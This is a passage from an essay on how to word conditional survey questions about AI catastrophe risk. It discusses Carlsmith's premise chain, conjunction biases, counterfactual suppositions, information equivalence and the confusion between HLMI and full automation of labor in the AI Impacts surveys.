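The other part is about leaving out alternative routes and which side has to satisfy a list of conditions. Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways that things could go well. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because any single item on that list is enough for survival, so moderate answers raise the chance of survival just as they had lowered the chance of catastrophe. He gave an example in which survival instead requires several conditions to hold together. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare,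 a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then leave only a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive with only two of those three, so the product understates the chance of survival. That is fair, but the same objection applies to his own chain. His better point is that some events require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, and that those conditions still apply when a single question covers them all. Someone who judges a long story as a whole may not notice how many conditions it requires.

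There is good evidence that people mistakenly judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though a break in relations with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one. The invasion made the break easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Anyone with a vivid story in mind is liable to make the same error when answering an undivided question about AI catastrophe.

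Both formats can mislead, in opposite directions, and the Carlsmith data don't show which misleads more. The superforecasters' median overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their median answers to the separate steps (0.2%). This gap looks like the bias Soares described, but some of it may come from multiplying medians, which is unreliable (as in the LEAP example). Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave answers that multiply to 44% and an overall probability of 65%. His gap is partly deliberate, because he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and had also moved towards the views of other pessimists. Carlsmith's own three-step version also comes to 5%, but he had tried to make the versions agree. Soares got 77% from three steps and about 69% from six, and thought both too low.

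A longer chain of assumptions can still account for how they depend on each other. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of its steps to get 0.4%, and one of its authors, replying to a commenter, agreed that the steps are "massively correlated". The forecast's 46% for a huge expansion of chip production already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and would be much lower without them. But readers again have to judge intuitively whether 46% is high enough.

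### Listing the ways something could happen

Dividing an event into parts can also raise the probability people assign to it. Tversky and Derek Koehler's 1994 explanation, support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that spelling out the possibilities brings more evidence to mind. In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were judged separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

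The parts in that experiment are alternatives, so their probabilities add. The steps of a chain are all necessary, so their probabilities multiply. A survey that asks separately about extinction through engineered viruses, through war between AI-equipped states and through runaway AI will therefore usually produce a higher total than one that asks about extinction from AI. A survey that asks whether the AI will exist, be deployed, escape control and defeat every attempt to stop it will tend to produce a lower one. (The first effect has exceptions. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing untypical examples, which bring little to mind, can lower the estimate.)

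The same goes for lists of ways to avoid disaster. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein reduce the case for worry to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then classify the ways humanity might survive. Two premises leave little room for the multiple-stage fallacy, but a questionnaire that asked for the probability of each survival story would probably make survival look more likely than a single question about survival as a whole. A question writer who itemises one side should itemise the other too, or at least show the list to only half of the respondents to measure its effect.

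### Finding the steps by research

Carlsmith chose premises that matched his own uncertainties. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends borrowing someone else's breakdown and filling in one's own numbers, on the grounds that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. The reviewers more or less did this, but several wanted different premises. Neel Nanda wanted a separate premise for "warning shots" (early failures that alert the world to the danger), and Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition of dangerous AI with his own.

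The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which steps matter before asking about them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events along the way that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a good deal. The researchers turned these into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each event and said how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

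The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which is roughly how far the answer would move a person's estimate on average. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 5%, an event with a 30% chance of happening might raise that estimate to 12% if it happened and lower it to 2% if it didn't. The average change is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.2 percentage points. A dramatic step is often not worth a question. An event that would raise the estimate to 50%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, moves it by less than one point on average. The institute's measure uses a more complicated formula but follows the same logic.

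Most of the questions were barely informative about extinction. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by 6.3% on average, and the third best reduced it by under 2%. Even so, among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. These figures are rough because they come from eight forecasters who spent no more than a minute on each question. McCaslin and colleagues concede that the work was very labour-intensive and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

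A tree, unlike a chain, leaves out no route to extinction, because respondents say what they would think both if each event happens and if it does not. But the choice of events still depends on whom the researchers interview. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, people worried about AI cared most about questions on whether researchers can make AI share human goals, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A tree built from one group's interviews would have missed much of what could change the other group's minds.

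A project to model the risks of transformative AI began by diagramming the hypotheses that experts argue about and how each bears on the others, with plans to add probabilities later. Its members reasoned that asking when HLMI will arrive is no use if experts understand the term differently or reject it. They therefore designed a task in which an expert groups cards bearing terms from AI safety, explains the grouping, and adds or duplicates cards where needed. When they described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and didn't yet know how to summarise the results. The task is a promising way to find steps that respondents would not recognise, but there is no evidence yet that it produces better estimates.

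### Starting from the catastrophe

A survey can also ask respondents to assume an outcome and judge what caused it. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to divide the probability among several possible causes, that is, to estimate P(cause given H) for each.

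Respondents don't have to multiply probabilities, which would lower their answers, and a researcher who puts the catastrophe at 1% can answer the same question as one who puts it at 50%. The respondents disagreed widely about which cause was most likely, which was useful because the survey was meant to decide which scenarios deserved more study. Each respondent would also have to give P(H) for the survey to measure how likely any scenario is overall.

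These respondents could easily suppose that the catastrophe had happened, because thinking about it was their job. Scott Alexander, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, notes that people who find the whole subject stupid may never have returned the earlier, broader surveys, and they would probably like this supposition even less. The format also needs causes that don't overlap, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett admit that theirs sometimes did. They counted a catastrophe as due to AI whether humanity used too little AI or too much, and concede that they should have made this clearer to respondents.

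### When another step is worth asking about

Adding another step to a question is worthwhile when people who would give the same overall answer are likely to disagree about that step, the survey's users could act differently depending on who is right, and respondents can imagine the earlier steps well enough to answer. Otherwise, it is better to merge the step with an adjacent one.

Carlsmith's first and fifth premises are strong candidates for separate questions because his reviewers disagreed widely about them. Their answers ranged from 10% to over 99% on the first, and from below 1% to 95% on the fifth, which concerns permanent disempowerment. The premise about incentives is a weaker candidate, because six of the eleven reviewers who gave it a number chose 80% or 90%, and a question about whether anyone will build such AI could cover it. Whether safe AI is much harder to build is important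 to someone who funds technical research, but a general survey could include it in the question about large-scale damage. The last premise is mainly about what makes a future good, as Carlsmith observes of the superforecasters' 40%, so it does not belong among the forecasts being multiplied.

That leaves three questions for a general survey. Researchers should give a random half of the respondents the undivided question instead, to measure how much splitting it changes the answers.

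## Wording the supposition so that respondents accept it and picture the same world

Respondents can accept a supposition that begins with "if" or "suppose" and still picture very different worlds. A respondent who reads "if AGI exists by 2030" learns that progress was fast, and may conclude that companies were racing and skimped on safety tests. "If a treaty delayed AGI to 2060" describes an intervention, in a world where governments agreed and had thirty more years to prepare. She might put the risk of catastrophe at 8% in the first world and 3% in the second. Her answers are consistent, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of a thirty-year delay, because the two worlds differ in much more than the date.

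### Three meanings of "if"

A respondent asked to assume A can suppose that she has learned A is true and change her other beliefs to fit. She can also suppose that somebody brings A about, keeping her beliefs about everything that came before and considering only what A would lead to. Or she can imagine that at some point in the past, A had happened instead of what actually happened.

Learning that A happens and bringing A about lead to different probabilities of H whenever the causes of A also affect H. For example, let A be AGI arriving by 2030 and H be AGI causing a catastrophe. Say a respondent thinks AI companies are equally likely to be reckless or careful. If they are reckless, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If they are careful, the chances are 20% and 2%. Learning that AGI arrives by 2030 raises her probability that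 the companies are reckless from 50% to 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. But if AGI arrives by 2030 through a lucky discovery that was equally likely whether the companies were reckless or careful, she learns nothing about the companies, and her probability of catastrophe should be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

The philosopher Ernest Adams showed in 1970 how imagining a different past differs from learning a fact. Nearly everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because somebody shot him. Far fewer accept that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have. ESPAI's question about halving the inputs to AI progress over the past decade is about a different past, but it doesn't specify why an input was halved. If funding had been lower because investors lost interest, there would probably have been fewer researchers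 too, whereas a tax on AI companies might have left research effort much the same. This omission may explain some of the surprising answers of 0% and 100%, though Grace and colleagues don't suggest it.

Changing the verb may not be enough to make respondents reason differently. Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, in *The probability of causal conditionals*, found in three experiments that people judged both ordinary causal "if" statements and related statements about what would have happened by the conditional probability. It is safer to spell out who does what, and when:

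| Meaning | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Learning that A is true | "Suppose you learn in 2031 that a company built AGI the year before." |
| Someone brings A about | "Suppose that in 2027 governments sign and enforce a treaty that delays AGI until 2060." |
| A had happened instead | "Suppose that from 2015 a tax had halved investment in AI, with everything before 2015 unchanged." |

Policymakers usually need estimates of a scenario's effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends building forecasts around how AI timelines or capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. If respondents treat such a scenario as news, their answers may suggest the opposite of the effect they expect. For example, governments might spend heavily on AI safety only after something has frightened them, so learning of the spending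 could raise a respondent's estimate of the danger even if she thinks the spending reduces it.

### When respondents give a different probability

Respondents who picture the intended world may still report the wrong probability. *Conditionals and conditional probability* (Evans, Handley and Over, 2003) reports three experiments in which participants were told how often each combination of p and q occurred, then asked for the probability of a statement of the form "if p then q". Half of the participants gave the conditional probability of q given p, and most of the others gave the joint probability of p and q.

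A later version of the task, first run in France, used seven chips: three square and black, one square and white, two round and black, and one round and white. Participants judged how likely it was that "if the chip is square, then it is black" for a chip drawn at random. The conditional probability is 3/4, because three of the four square chips are black. The joint probability is 3/7, because three of all seven chips are both square and black. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* (Nakamura, Shao and colleagues, 2018) reports that over 60% of the French participants gave the conditional probability and about 15% gave the joint probability.

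They also report that the error disappeared in studies of everyday statements, such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". This is encouraging, because AI questions are much more like those statements than like questions about chips in a box. But almost everyone expects global warming to continue, so the joint and conditional probabilities are too close for that example to expose the error. Many AI questions suppose something that respondents consider unlikely. *The probability of conditionals* (López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird, 2021) cites evidence that people's judgements of "if" statements match the conditional probability only when A is reasonably probable.

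López-Astorga and colleagues think the error arises because people who read "if A then H" first picture only the case where both are true. In their example, 3 people in 10 have both a symptom and a disease, and 2 in 10 have the symptom alone. Someone who pictures only the first case answers 3/10. To reach the right answer, 3/5, they also have to picture the people who have the symptom but don't have the disease, and ignore everyone without the symptom.

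A question writer can do part of this work for her by stating the assumption in its own sentence and asking for a count within it:

"Imagine 100 futures in which such AI exists by the end of 2050. In how many of them does AI cause human extinction by the end of 2100?"

No AI survey seems to have compared questions worded as counts with the usual wording. The best evidence for using counts comes from problems that give people all the numbers. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that restating such problems as counts of people raised the share of correct answers from about a sixth to almost half. Respondents who have to produce the numbers themselves may benefit less.

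Practice also helps, since Nakamura and colleagues note that joint answers become rarer as people judge more chips. A survey could therefore begin with an easy practice question about rain and a cancelled match. Turning the statement into a bet doesn't help, because the French participants answered much the same way when the sentence began "I bet you 1 Euro that". Nakamura and colleagues also gave the task to 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students, who were more likely than the French participants to count all the chips, especially with bets. Their explanation, a more holistic style of thinking in East Asia, is speculative, but a wording tested in one country may not work in others.

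Another mistake is to reverse the question and give P(A given H). In 1982 David Eddy reported that about 95 of 100 doctors put a woman's chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75%, although the figures they were given implied about 8%. They had apparently confused this with the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, which was 79%. The same confusion could greatly inflate estimates of AI risk. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that superhuman AI will exist, and puts the risk of AI causing extinction at 5% if it exists and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her figures imply that if AI does cause extinction, the chance that superhuman AI exists is 3 / 3.2, or 94%. She should therefore answer 5% to "Would superhuman AI wipe us out?" but about 94% to the similar-sounding "Would it take superhuman AI to wipe us out?"

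The choice of connecting words may matter. In a German experiment, *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, participants rated inferences from P to Q and from Q to P. They rated the reverse inference lower with *wenn* ("if") and *im Falle, dass* ("in the event that"), about the same with *unter der Bedingung, dass* ("under the condition that"), and higher with *nur wenn* ("only if"). Participants didn't estimate probabilities, and English may differ, but these results are a reason to avoid "on condition that" and "only if" in a survey. Putting the assumption first, in the order events would happen, should also help. Asking for both probabilities one after the other might help too, since respondents would then see that the two questions are different.

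A respondent might also report how much A adds to the risk. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* discusses the idea that people judge causal statements partly by the difference P(H given A) − P(H given not A). Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 5% with the AI and 2% without it would then answer 3% instead of 5%. Asking for both figures, as in the three-question procedure, removes the reason to subtract.

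### What a supposition reveals about the rest of the world

The AGI and treaty questions share a problem that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied in a different setting in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a scenario have "information equivalence" if the feature that differs between them doesn't affect what respondents believe about the background. Without it, random assignment still shows that the change in wording affected the answers, but not that the feature did.

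In a July 2015 survey, 3,080 Americans read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't, and all said whether they would support using force against it. They also answered "placebo" questions about ten other features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion, and trade with the United States. These questions were about the country as it was ten years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't treat the features as results of its present system of government.

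In the simplest version, all ten features differed between the two groups. Respondents who had read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. They were less willing to attack it, but researchers couldn't tell from this version alone how much of that reluctance was due to democracy.

Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about any particular country had no noticeable effect. Adding details about the country's alliances, trade and military strength made respondents' beliefs about those details more alike. It also helped with closely related details, such as joint military exercises, but not with religion, race or oil. The best remedy was to describe a chance event that decided whether the country was a democracy. An officer shoots the president of a fragile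 democracy, and either the president survives and the country remains a democracy, or he dies and the army takes over. Because the outcome depends on chance, respondents have little reason to think that the two countries were different beforehand. Most of the background differences they assumed shrank considerably.

Respondents in all versions were less willing to attack a democracy, so the unwanted inferences had not created the main result. They could easily do so in another study, and neither of the useful remedies is complete. Adding too many details can make the country hard to believe in, and a detail can even strengthen an unwanted inference. If the scenario is set in the Middle East, for instance, respondents may infer even more about a country's religion from the word "democracy" than they would elsewhere. Accidents only work in certain places. An assassination could not turn a stable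 democracy like Belgium into a dictatorship, so the experiment shows what people think about fragile democracies, not democracies in general.

Respondents may also draw inferences from the accident. Another experiment used a lottery for places at a company's day-care centre, and the winners and losers still pictured somewhat different companies. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that people who had "won" assumed there were many places and people who had "lost" assumed there were few, so the scenario should have given the odds.

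An AI survey could use a close vote in the same way:

"In 2028, governments vote on a treaty that would delay the most powerful AI systems by ten years. It [passes / fails] by one vote."

Both groups then imagine governments that came close to agreeing, so a difference in their estimates of catastrophe is better evidence about the effect of the delay itself. A placebo question could ask how many countries required safety tests for AI in 2027, the year before the vote. If the two groups give different answers, the wording has also changed how they picture the world before the vote. The result would apply only to worlds in which such a treaty nearly passes, where people probably already take the danger seriously.

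Information equivalence is needed when a question asks what an action would change, but not when it asks respondents to suppose they have learned that A is true. Someone who learns that AGI exists by 2030 *should* revise her opinion of how careful the companies were, and a detail that prevents this would distort her forecast.

### Background conditions: what to fix and what to leave open

ESPAI respondents date HLMI on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This clearly rules out a world war, but it is less clear whether it rules out a law against training larger AI models. Such a law would certainly disrupt research, but respondents who support it might not call the disruption negative. One respondent may therefore allow for regulation in her forecast while another assumes none, and their dates will differ even if they agree about everything else. A clearer,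 though clumsier, wording is "Assume that no war, pandemic or law stops AI research for more than a year".

The question about HLMI's long-run impact has the opposite problem because it gave no date or background. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the scenarios didn't make clear what the AI would be able to do or when. Respondents who imagined HLMI in 2030 were picturing a world with much less time to prepare than respondents who imagined it in 2130.

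The "business as usual" scenario, one of two in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, makes quite a strong assumption by ruling out new measures against AI risks, although its name suggests no assumption at all. A respondent has to decide whether laws that have been passed but not yet enforced count as new. She also has to imagine governments that watch harm from AI grow for five years and do nothing more about it. If she infers that these governments are unusually weak or indifferent, she may expect them to handle everything else badly too, and her estimates will be higher than the lack of new measures alone would justify.

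Telling respondents what to assume about regulation also changes which probability the survey measures. If a respondent puts the risk from such AI at 3% with new safety laws and 8% without them, and thinks there is a 60% chance of such laws if the AI exists, her overall estimate of the risk given that AI is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 8% = 5%. If the survey tells her to assume no new laws, she will answer 8%. That is a legitimate answer to a question about inaction, but a newspaper that leaves out the condition will overstate her overall estimate by more than half.

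A background detail is worth fixing if respondents would otherwise fill it in differently, if it affects the outcome, and if the survey's users don't need its uncertainty included in the answer. The same detail may belong in one survey and not in another:

| Background detail | To forecast what follows from the AI | To measure the effect of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI arrives | Fix a date or a short range | Fix it in both versions, unless the policy is a delay |
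| New regulation | Leave open | Vary it if it is the policy, otherwise fix it |
| War or economic collapse | Leave open | Exclude it in both versions |
| Safety research before the policy begins | Leave open | Describe it in the same words in both versions |

Some details are results of the assumption. The arrival of AGI may lead governments to pass safety laws, so telling respondents to assume there are no such laws would remove one of the ways AGI affects the risk of catastrophe. Sometimes that is the aim. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving such a detail to some respondents and withholding it from others to find out how much of an effect works through it. A survey could describe the arrival of AGI with and without the safety laws and compare how much each description changes respondents' estimates of that risk.

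A short sentence can sometimes rule out the most misleading inference. ESPAI asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and added, "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Without that sentence, some respondents would have imagined only the more careful companies slowing down, and so judged a slowdown dangerous. In 2023 about 35% preferred slower progress, 38% faster, and 27% the current speed. Respondents could still differ about who would cause the change and how, but they were not disagreeing about which companies it would put ahead.

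### When respondents won't suppose it

Each detail a writer adds to the supposition gives respondents one more thing to reject. The most obvious sign of rejection is a refusal to take part. Other respondents skip the question or object in a comment. An answer of zero, like the one Pat Hayes gave Kruel, is the hardest sign to interpret, especially in a spreadsheet that contains only the number.

Questions about dates let sceptics answer honestly. Some ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years away a milestone was. Grace and colleagues recorded those answers as 100,000,000 years, and the exact figure made no difference to the results. The question about HLMI's impact gave sceptics no such option, because every available answer assumed that HLMI would exist.

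Some of the resistance is reasonable. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that, to someone certain that A is false, the question of what happens if A is true means nothing "except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses". That question is still worth asking, and the survey can make it explicit: "Even if you think such AI will never exist, please suppose for this question that it does. We ask separately how likely you think it is." *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning* reports that some people, especially those of higher general ability, take a premise as true without being told to, but that studies of deduction need to instruct participants to do so. AI researchers may be better at this than most people, but even they benefit from knowing that supposing something doesn't mean agreeing with it.

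A distant date makes an assumption easier to accept, which is why a commenter's suggested rewording of Kruel's question included "in 100 years". But respondents will then imagine a century of safety research, so researchers will learn little from their answers about AI that arrives in ten years. Leaving out the date, as ESPAI did, lets respondents choose one they can believe in, but it also makes the question vague, which annoyed van Erven. If the survey's users care about early AI, it is better to keep the early date and find another way to deal with respondents who reject the assumption.

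A survey can offer the answer "I can't suppose this" to measure how many people reject the premise, but this option also attracts people who don't want to think. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that "no opinion" options drew in many respondents who could have given a meaningful answer, particularly late in a questionnaire. A follow-up question for those who write zero avoids most of this problem: "Do you mean that such AI would not cause extinction, or that such AI will not exist?" It takes a few seconds to answer and would have made clear what Hayes meant.

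A box where respondents can give their reasons reveals even more. Without the reason Paul Cohen gave, his "near zero" would have looked like an opinion about dangerous AI. But somebody has to read and classify all the replies. According to AI Impacts, ESPAI puts its additional open-ended questions to a random subset of respondents, which would be enough to estimate how common such reasons are.

### Dietterich's refusal and the reply from AI Impacts

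Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions because many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", he said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher expects, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much to worry.

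His objection to the HLMI assumption is weaker than it looks. The wording was "Assume for the purpose of this question", so respondents didn't have to believe the assumption, and they were free to put all of their probability on good outcomes. 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The 5% in the headlines didn't depend on the assumption either, since the median was the same for a question without it, about "future AI advances" causing extinction or something similar. He could have made a better case against another version, which asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing such an outcome. A hurried reader could easily take the inability for granted and estimate only how likely it would be to cause that outcome.

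The criticism that the survey as a whole concentrates on existential risk is partly about which topics deserve attention, so rewording the questions would not answer it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

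AI Impacts' *FAQ* doesn't mention Dietterich, but it answers the suspicion that people like him are missing from the results. Its main evidence is that 95% of those who started the survey finished it and that few questions were skipped. It calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped had been among the least worried, the true medians would fall at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the existing answers, which are both still 5%. This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that unconcerned researchers started the survey and gave up in disgust.

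Those rates describe only people who had already started. AI Impacts adds that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which is roughly 490 people, given that 2,778 answered. If all 490 would have given less than 5%, the median would move to about the 41st percentile of the answers received, so they alone could not lower it very far. But the survey went to 18,459 working addresses, and about 15,200 of those researchers never saw a question. If they all would have answered zero, the true median would be zero, and the 95% completion rate would be unchanged.

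Nobody thinks many people avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, and AI Impacts has an argument against it. The invitation did not mention risk, and hardly anyone quit on reaching those questions, so it would be surprising if many had stayed away because they expected them. That is a fair point, but people who have begun a survey have already spent time on it and will receive $50 at the end, which gives them a reason to continue. Dietterich also compared the questions with those of "previous years", so he would have known the subject despite the vague invitation.

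Most people who ignore a survey probably have more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, also ignored the 2023 invitation, because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. In 2024, AI Impacts offered people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Two of the twelve who did so feared consequences of this kind of research, one being that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Those twelve chose to respond, so their answers don't show how common that view is among the thousands who didn't.

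AI Impacts suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and using the extra replies to estimate the bias. That would be a better test than any completion rate, because it would bring in people who otherwise never start. Higher payment might still not persuade people who object on principle. On the page where people decline, the survey could ask them only how likely it is that HLMI will ever exist, which doesn't require them to assume anything.

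## Defining the AI system being supposed

A respondent who supposes that HLMI exists still has to work out what HLMI is. ESPAI describes AI that can do all human work in two ways, as HLMI and as the full automation of labor (FAOL), and respondents expect the two to arrive more than fifty years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

HLMI exists when unaided machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL exists when machines "could be built" to meet the same standard in "all occupations". Both definitions include instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

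Grace and colleagues give the dates up to 2023, and Portfolio gives those for 2024:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order is also odd, because FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

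The gap appears even in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that respondents in the 2023 round who were asked for the chance of a milestone within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs.

The exact FAOL dates are less reliable. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so any later date for them comes from a curve the researchers fitted to their answers. The report on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. Respondents may have used such round numbers just to mean "a very long time".

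### Testing the explanations

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their average probabilities for the next 20 years were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose that the two are the same event and that a major disruption would prevent it for those 20 years. For the condition to explain the whole gap, the chance of no disruption would have to be 12.3% / 34.7%, or about 35%. Respondents would have to be pessimistic enough to think that a major disruption to science is likely within two decades. The calculation is rough because it treats averages as one person's beliefs, but the condition can hardly account for most of the gap.

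Respondents' other answers are evidence against another possible explanation, that "occupation" made them think of physical work, which they expected robots to master much later. Before the FAOL question, they named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, was in computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in science. If respondents had been thinking of the limits of robots, they would have named plumbers more often than programmers. In the same survey, the 50% date for a machine that can install the wiring in a new house was only 17 years away.

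Some respondents may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. The name "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces, whereas "machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, which would be enough to delay full adoption indefinitely. However, in the version with fixed dates, the median respondent gave retail sales a 50% chance of being fully automatable by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. If respondents were thinking about adoption, they expected shops to replace their staff fairly quickly. That is possible, but it seems more likely that most understood "automatable" correctly for single jobs. Grace and colleagues suggested both physical work and adoption as explanations in their preprint, but left both out of the journal version.

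The word "task" is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that tasks are the most fine-grained descriptions of work in O*NET, the American database of occupations that many automation studies use. Examples from automation research include "moving an object" and "performing a calculation". A machine could do every such task and still fail at the job, which also involves deciding what to do next and noticing mistakes. If it does each of twenty steps correctly 95% of the time and never corrects an error, it gets all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). On this reading, HLMI is easier to achieve than FAOL, and the respondents were consistently answering two different questions.

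The earlier questions about jobs probably matter too. Respondents had named one of the last occupations and forecast when machines would be able to do it. Someone who has written 2110 for that job can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. This may have improved the FAOL forecasts, because the date for "every" occupation depends on the hardest one. HLMI respondents may have thought about typical tasks instead. In 2023 the forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years, three years later than the forecast for every task. Different people answered about different tasks, so this only weakly suggests that respondents don't take "every" literally.

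Adamczewski also found that FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while HLMI answers never split like that. Since respondents were randomly assigned to groups, the most likely reason is that people understood FAOL in at least two ways.

A split-sample experiment could separate the explanations by varying all five differences independently. Researchers would ask about either tasks or occupations, with or without the sentence about disruption, the earlier questions about jobs, and a statement that physical work counts. They would also use a name that suggests adoption or one that doesn't. With 1,600 respondents split across the 2⁵ = 32 versions, only 50 would see each one, but researchers could measure the effect of the disruption sentence by comparing the 800 people who saw it with the 800 who didn't. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. According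 to Portfolio, the survey team still doesn't know why the gap in the 2024 round is so large.

Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions into one forecast, partly because he found that the HLMI results had received far more coverage than the others. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, and he advises against quoting the 50% date alone. His complaint about selective reporting is fair, but if respondents had different things in mind when answering the two questions, the combined figures are not a forecast of either, so it is safer to publish the two sets of results separately.

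### The clairvoyant test

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed that a question is clear if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. The clairvoyant knows every future fact, including every product launch, test result and wage, but can't read the writer's mind. If the question were "Will it rain in London tomorrow?", she would have to ask where in London and whether a few drops count. She could answer if it were reworded as "Will the Heathrow weather station record at least 1 mm of rain tomorrow?", which specifies both the place and the amount.

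"Will AGI exist by 2030?" is a bad survey question because researchers disagree about whether AGI exists now. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The questionnaire defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. Even someone who could see the future would have to ask how many tasks make a wide range, and whether the person is trained in each of them. Some of the disagreement may be about what existing systems can do, but people who agree about that could easily give different answers because the definition is vague.

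The same survey defined "superintelligence" as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed. The clairvoyant would ask how much better "considerably" means, and whether the AI has to beat one expert or a whole laboratory. "Human-level AI" doesn't specify which human. It also suggests a single level, although a machine can be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at tidying a kitchen.

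The vagueness of "AGI" also affects conditional questions. Asked to suppose that AGI exists in 2030, a researcher who thinks it arrived this year will picture something like today's models. A colleague who thinks it is ten years away will picture something much more powerful. If the first puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the second at 10%, they may still agree about how dangerous any particular system would be.

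### Rewriting "human-level AI"

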